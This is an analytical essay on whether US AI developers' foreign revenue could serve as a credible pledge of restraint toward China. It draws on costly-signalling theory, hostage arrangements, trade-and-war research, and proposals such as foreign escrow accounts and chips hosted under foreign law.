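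Overseas revenue could become more important to Chinese developers and to Beijing. It is growing quickly and already makes up more than half of sales at MiniMax and Moonshot. Chinese developers also face fierce competition at home, so once chips are no longer scarce, they may find foreign customers harder to replace than American developers would. If Beijing came to see AI services as a major export industry, it would have more at stake in foreign sales, as it already does with electric cars.

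For now, foreign governments have more influence over Chinese AI as suppliers of chips than as customers. But the US government has used much of that influence by cutting off the supply. To use the rest to restrain the Chinese government, it would have to offer to restore some of the supply or threaten to cut off the chips that Chinese companies can still get.

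## Foreign revenue as a pledge of restraint

Suppose the United States is about to build AI far more powerful than China's and wants to convince Beijing that it won't use that AI to attack or blackmail China. American officials could point out that Anthropic and OpenAI earn perhaps $42 billion a year abroad, and that aggression would put this money at risk. If Beijing didn't believe them, it might attack first, while it could still stop the United States. Political scientists call this preventive war, and Patell and Guest favor a strategy of restraint to reduce the danger of it.

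For this to reassure Beijing, Chinese leaders must be able to tell in advance that Washington would hold back, and trust that future American governments would too.

### Tying hands, sunk costs and hostages

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two basic ways leaders can make a promise or threat believable by attaching a cost to it. They can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they don't follow through. For example, a president who publicly promises to defend an ally will lose votes by abandoning it. They can also sink costs, which means bearing them at the start, whatever happens next, as when a country mobilizes its troops. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this also creates a greater risk of war.

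Slantchev argues that a single military move can both sink costs and tie hands. A developer's expansion abroad can also do both. The money it spent on opening an office in Munich is a sunk cost, gone whether or not the United States attacks anyone. The office's future sales are closer to tying hands, because they are at risk only if customers would leave over an attack.

Only future sales can serve as a pledge. Patell and Guest explain why sunk costs fail, and their argument can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States $100 billion, and an aggressive American government would gain $50 billion by dominating China later. A peaceful government would pay up to $100 billion to reassure China and avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to $150 billion, because reassuring China would also give it the chance to attack. An aggressive government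 would therefore pay any sum that a peaceful one would, so China can't tell from the payment which kind it faces.

Tying hands doesn't reveal a government's intentions, at least in the simplest version of the model. Peaceful and aggressive governments both make the promise, and both keep it if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from attacking. Foreign revenue could therefore restrain a government that China has good reason to distrust, but it could not show that a government is trustworthy, especially since developers sell abroad for profit whoever is in the White House.

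Rulers who did not trust each other and had no court to appeal to once exchanged hostages. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) describes the nuclear balance of terror as a massive modern version of this practice. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) applies the idea to business, where a company can support an agreement by putting up something it would lose if it broke the agreement.

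A good hostage has to be valuable to the giver, but it can be dangerous if the holder wants it too much. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, warns that the holder may contrive a breach of the agreement in order to keep the hostage. If a king loves his two daughters equally and only has to show good faith, Williamson advises him to send the ugly one. (A plain hostage has a drawback, which is that it does less to compensate the holder if the king really does break his word.)

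Foreign revenue has two weaknesses as a pledge of American restraint. A German company that cancels Claude to punish Washington loses a useful model, so carrying out the threat also hurts the company. And China is the country that needs the protection, but its government cannot order German companies to cancel.

Another weakness of penalties that depend on a third party, according to Schelling, is that someone can offer the third party something to waive them. For instance, Washington could offer Germany lower tariffs if German companies kept buying. But he adds that a commitment to many people is harder to undo than a commitment to one. Foreign revenue has this advantage because it comes from so many businesses that Washington could not easily bargain with them all, though it could bargain with their governments.

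### When the pledge holds

Foreign revenue works as a pledge at time *t* only if

*wL*(*t*) ≥ *G*(*t*).

*L* is the lasting loss to developers after they replace what sales they can. *w* is the weight the government gives to each dollar of that loss. If it minds a $10 billion loss to developers as much as a $2 billion loss of its own, *w* is 0.2. *G* is what the government expects to gain from coercion, minus other costs such as retaliation. Patell and Guest derive the same condition for tying hands in general, with a single penalty in place of *wL*.

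The table applies the condition to an imaginary leading state at three dates. All the numbers are invented, and *L* covers every year in which sales would be lower.

| | 2027 | 2029 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting loss to developers (*L*) | $200 billion | $100 billion | $400 billion |
| Weight the government gives it (*w*) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Loss as the government sees it (*wL*) | $50 billion | $25 billion | $100 billion |
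| Gain from coercion (*G*) | $30 billion | $30 billion | $500 billion |
| Does the pledge hold? | Yes | No | No |

Between 2027 and 2029, foreign sales stay the same but domestic demand grows, so developers could replace more of any foreign sales they lost. A rival who watched only foreign revenue would not see that the pledge had failed.

By 2031, foreign sales have grown so much that the lasting loss, *L*, is twice what it was in 2027. But AI can now disable most of the rival's defenses, and the gain from coercion, *G*, has grown much faster. *L* would have to be $2 trillion for the pledge to hold. Better AI tends to raise both *L* and *G* because it is worth more to customers and more useful as a weapon, so the pledge could be worthless even when foreign sales are at a record high.

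The pledge has a problem even in 2027, when it still holds. If the rival can foresee that the pledge will not hold in 2031, the rival has a reason to attack before then, while it is still strong enough. Reassurance would have to last as long as the leading state's advantage. That might not be very long. Patell and Guest note that if the rival expects to catch up, restraint would only need to last until it did.

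### Power shifts and changing intentions

A power shift is a change in relative strength that gives a state new reasons to break earlier promises. The table shows it as the rise in *G*, but it can also reduce *wL*. States usually keep promises partly because they will need other countries' cooperation later. Patell and Guest point out that a state with overwhelmingly powerful AI might no longer need that cooperation, and might be too rich to care about foreign subscriptions. They expect that such a state would still lose something by breaking its promises, since ruling as a hated tyrant is less attractive than prospering among willing partners, but they doubt that this would be enough to restrain it.

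Intentions can also change while power stays the same, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. Let *p* be the chance that the United States will have a government willing to attack despite the lost sales. China avoids the cost of a preventive war, *c*, by waiting, but risks an even larger loss, *V*, if the United States later attacks. It is better off waiting only if

*p* ≤ *c*/*V*.

If domination by the United States would be five times as bad for China as a preventive war, China can tolerate up to a 20 percent chance of domination before war becomes the better option. Suppose each presidential election carries a 15 percent chance of bringing to power a government that would seek to dominate China. China could tolerate the risk from one election, but over two elections the chance rises to about 28 percent. Even a president whom Beijing trusted completely could not remove the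 risk from later elections by making promises.

The same formula also gives some reason for hope, because a weak pledge could matter if China were already close to being reassured. China doesn't need certainty to be reassured, and it may doubt that AI can give any country such an advantage. Suppose it sees a 60 percent chance that AI can, a 70 percent chance that the United States would then get there first, and a 60 percent chance that it would then attack. The overall risk is about 25 percent. If concern for foreign sales reduced the last figure to 45 percent, the overall risk would fall to about 19 percent, just low enough for China to wait. Patell and Guest recommend combining several measures for a similar reason.

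### What research on trade and war predicts

Political scientists have long argued about whether trade prevents war. *How trade affects international interactions* (Polachek, 2007) quotes Montesquieu, who wrote in 1748 that "Peace is the natural effect of trade." The British writer Norman Angell made the best-known modern case in *The Great Illusion* (1910). He argued that conquest was no longer profitable, because war would wreck the finance and trade on which the victor also depended. He said war would be futile, though people often remember him as having said it was impossible. His actual claim was a much better prediction of the First World War, which began four years later.

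Starting in the late 1990s, the political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett found statistical support for this view. In their data, pairs of countries that traded more had fewer military disputes. *Investing in the Peace* (Gartzke, Li and Boehmer, 2001) reports that among neighboring countries, trade had a larger effect than democracy or alliances.

In *Economic Interdependence*, Barbieri (1996) examined pairs of countries from 1870 to 1938, a sample that included 270 military disputes and 14 wars. According to Gartzke and colleagues, she found that trade increased conflict, but they suspect this result came from how she measured interdependence. Oneal and Russett replied that the pattern appeared only among pairs of countries with little opportunity to fight. On balance, this evidence favors a modest peaceful effect, but it concerns trade between the two countries that might fight.

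If Angell, Oneal and Russett are right, the United States should be most careful with the countries that buy the most American AI, and more careful as sales grow. However, a conflict may reduce those sales less than expected. Barbieri and Jack Levy found that countries often kept trading with each other even while at war.

Morrow (1999) argues in *How Could Trade Affect Conflict?* that trade could make conflict either more or less likely. It makes a country less willing to start a fight, but it also makes the other country less willing to resist, which encourages the first to make demands. If German companies could not manage without Claude, Washington might expect Berlin to give in during a dispute and so push harder.

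Gartzke and colleagues go further and argue that the cost of lost trade generally can't prevent war. In their example, two countries compete for $100 and have an equal chance of winning a war. War would cost country A $20. It would cost country B between $0 and $40, with every amount equally likely, and only B knows its cost. A offers B $30, which is what B could expect to get by fighting if its cost were average. B would do better by fighting if its cost were below $20, so the chance of war is 50 percent.

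Now suppose that peace also brings each country $10 from trade. A knows that B wants to keep the trade, so it cuts its offer to $20, and the chance of war is still 50 percent. But this result depends on how A chooses its offer. If A picks the offer with the best average outcome for itself, trade prevents war in the same example.

| How A chooses its offer | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
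| Offers what the average B would just accept | $30, 50% chance of war | $20, 50% chance of war |
| Chooses the best offer for itself | $40, 25% chance of war | $40, no war |

In the second row, A doesn't cut its offer, because A would now lose trade in a war too. The claim that lost trade generally can't prevent war therefore looks too strong, and Morrow's more cautious conclusion is easier to defend.

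Morrow agrees with Gartzke and colleagues that trade can also help by giving countries a way to show determination without fighting. In 1911, during a dispute between France and Germany over Morocco, France and Britain began to withdraw money from German banks. This caused a financial crisis, and Germany gave way in November. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States sold British pounds and threatened to block Britain's access to the International Monetary Fund, and Britain stopped fighting. In both cases, a country showed it was serious by damaging an economic tie it also valued.

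This theory predicts that foreign AI revenue would be most informative when a government gave it up. A government that cut off its own developers' foreign sales during a crisis would show that it cared more about the dispute than about the money, which is nearly the opposite of a pledge of restraint. Beijing could reasonably have concluded from the June 2026 ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models that Washington's *w* is low, even though the ban was not meant as a message to China.

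Gartzke and colleagues' data, for 1951 to 1985, suggest that financial and monetary ties did more for peace than trade did. If this still holds, foreign ownership of AI companies might matter more than foreign subscriptions. But almost all of that period fell within the Cold War, and nobody then sold anything much like access to Claude.

The political scientist Dale Copeland offers a third theory in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), that trade encourages peace only while leaders expect it to continue. Once they expect to lose markets or raw materials, they have more reason to start a crisis. The theory predicts that foreign revenue would stop restraining Washington well before the sales disappeared. If US officials became convinced that Europe would switch to its own models by 2030 whatever Washington did, they would have little future revenue there to protect.

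Copeland's theory also applies to the rival. China has more to fear from losing chips than from losing American customers, so tighter chip controls could make it more willing to risk a crisis, regardless of how many foreign customers American AI developers have. But the theory depends on leaders' expectations of future trade, which are hard to measure. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, criticize such theories for not tracing these expectations to objective features of the international system. Without an independent measure, analysts can too easily conclude after a war that leaders must have been pessimistic.

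### Long contracts

A five-year contract makes foreign revenue more predictable, but by itself it weakens the pledge, because a customer who has agreed to pay until 2031 can't easily leave after an American attack. To avoid this, the contract would need a clause that let the customer cancel if the US government did certain things.

Schelling advises attaching penalties to visible acts, because otherwise the two sides can argue about whether anyone has broken the rules. A clause penalizing loss of access to the model would be easy to apply, but one penalizing secret cyberattacks would not, since the attacker would deny responsibility and a court in Frankfurt would have trouble establishing it. Customers who wanted a cheaper supplier would also have a reason to claim an attack had occurred, which is Williamson's problem of the contrived breach.

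The customer can enforce such a contract by stopping payment, so nobody has to seize anything. But Congress could forbid developers to sign these clauses, much as it already forbids American companies to join certain foreign boycotts.

### Prepayments held abroad

Customers could instead pay in advance into an account at a bank, for example in Switzerland, which would release the money to developers monthly. If the United States broke its promise, the bank would return the remaining money to the customers. A full year of payments to Anthropic and OpenAI would total $42 billion.

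If customers paid each January, the account would be almost empty by December, and a patient government would wait until then to attack. Patell and Guest see the same weakness in any escrow (money or property held by a third party) with a fixed repayment schedule. Customers could solve this by topping up the account every month to keep a year's payments in it. If the account paid no interest, tying up $42 billion would cost them about $2.1 billion a year at a 5 percent rate.

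The bank is another weak point, because the US government could threaten to cut it off from dollar payments unless it released the money to the developers. But compensating the developers from the Treasury would not undo the pledge, because the government would be paying the penalty itself.

Depositing the government's own money would be more direct. Patell and Guest discuss this as a reducible cost, which a state pays at the start and recovers by keeping its promise. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* describes experiments in which even low reducible costs could make a signal more credible. But the experiments can't show whether Beijing would trust a small deposit from a country about to become overwhelmingly powerful. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artifacts.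 They admit that the United States is very unlikely to agree to any such scheme today.

### Chips and models under foreign law

Patell and Guest's most practical suggestion is to keep American AI chips in a country that the United States has little control over. American developers could still use them remotely, so the pledge could last indefinitely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. If a tenth of Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute were in such a country, replacing it would cost roughly $9 billion a year, equal to about a fifth of their foreign sales.

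A host country may be tempted to keep chips held as a hostage, because it could use them itself. Williamson's reasoning suggests making the chips less attractive to the host, for instance by agreeing that it may destroy them but not keep them. The developer would also have to protect the model's parameters, which could be worth more than the hardware.

The home state could escape this arrangement in several ways. It could stop replacing the chips, which lose much of their value within a few years, while building more at home. It could also take them back by force. Patell and Guest answer that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack, so the United States would have to strike its rival and the host at the same time. That would make an attack harder, but perhaps not much harder for a state with an overwhelming advantage.

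A developer could also give a foreign company its own copy of a model to run under local law. Schelling observes that the right to be sued is useful because it lets a company make promises that others can enforce. If the foreign company cut off its customers on Washington's orders, a local court could seize its computers and bank accounts and perhaps order it to restore service. This arrangement would protect customers much better against a sudden ban like the one in June.

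Ownership would matter as much as location. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that American companies control, even when it is stored abroad, so an ordinary subsidiary would offer limited protection. An independent company would be safer, but the US government could still forbid the developer to send it newer models. The copy might then be well behind the best models within a year, and customers would have less reason to pay for it.

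All these arrangements need a host country willing to punish the United States for attacking someone else. A close ally might give in to American pressure, and Washington would hardly trust China's allies with its chips. Switzerland or Singapore might be acceptable to both sides, but either would be taking a large risk over a dispute between other countries.

### Customers in friendly countries

The pledge's hardest problem is that most of the customers are not the people who need protection. Suppose American developers sell $20 billion a year of AI to Europe, $20 billion to other friendly countries and nothing to China. The table shows how this revenue might protect Europe and China, using invented figures for how many customers would leave.

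| | If the United States spies on European customers | If the United States attacks China |
|---|---|---|
| European customers who leave | 50% | 5% |
| Other friendly customers who leave | 10% | 5% |
| Annual sales lost | $12 billion | $2 billion |

China gets a sixth as much protection as Europe, although it has much more to fear. Even the $2 billion estimate might be too high, because some customers in countries that feel threatened by China could approve of an attack on it.

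Friendly governments could strengthen the pledge by announcing beforehand that they would stop buying American AI if the United States attacked China. China would have good reason to doubt this promise, because keeping it would mean giving up the best available AI for the sake of a country that many of these governments also distrust, and each government would rather let the others boycott.

Selling more to China would put the revenue at risk more directly, but it would also give China the technology that American export controls are meant to withhold. By Hirschman's logic, it could make China more vulnerable to coercion, unless China could replace the models more easily than American developers could replace the sales.

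American export controls have reduced Nvidia's sales to China, and Anthropic refuses to sell to Chinese companies. These decisions may be justified on security grounds, but they leave American companies with less to lose from a conflict with China.
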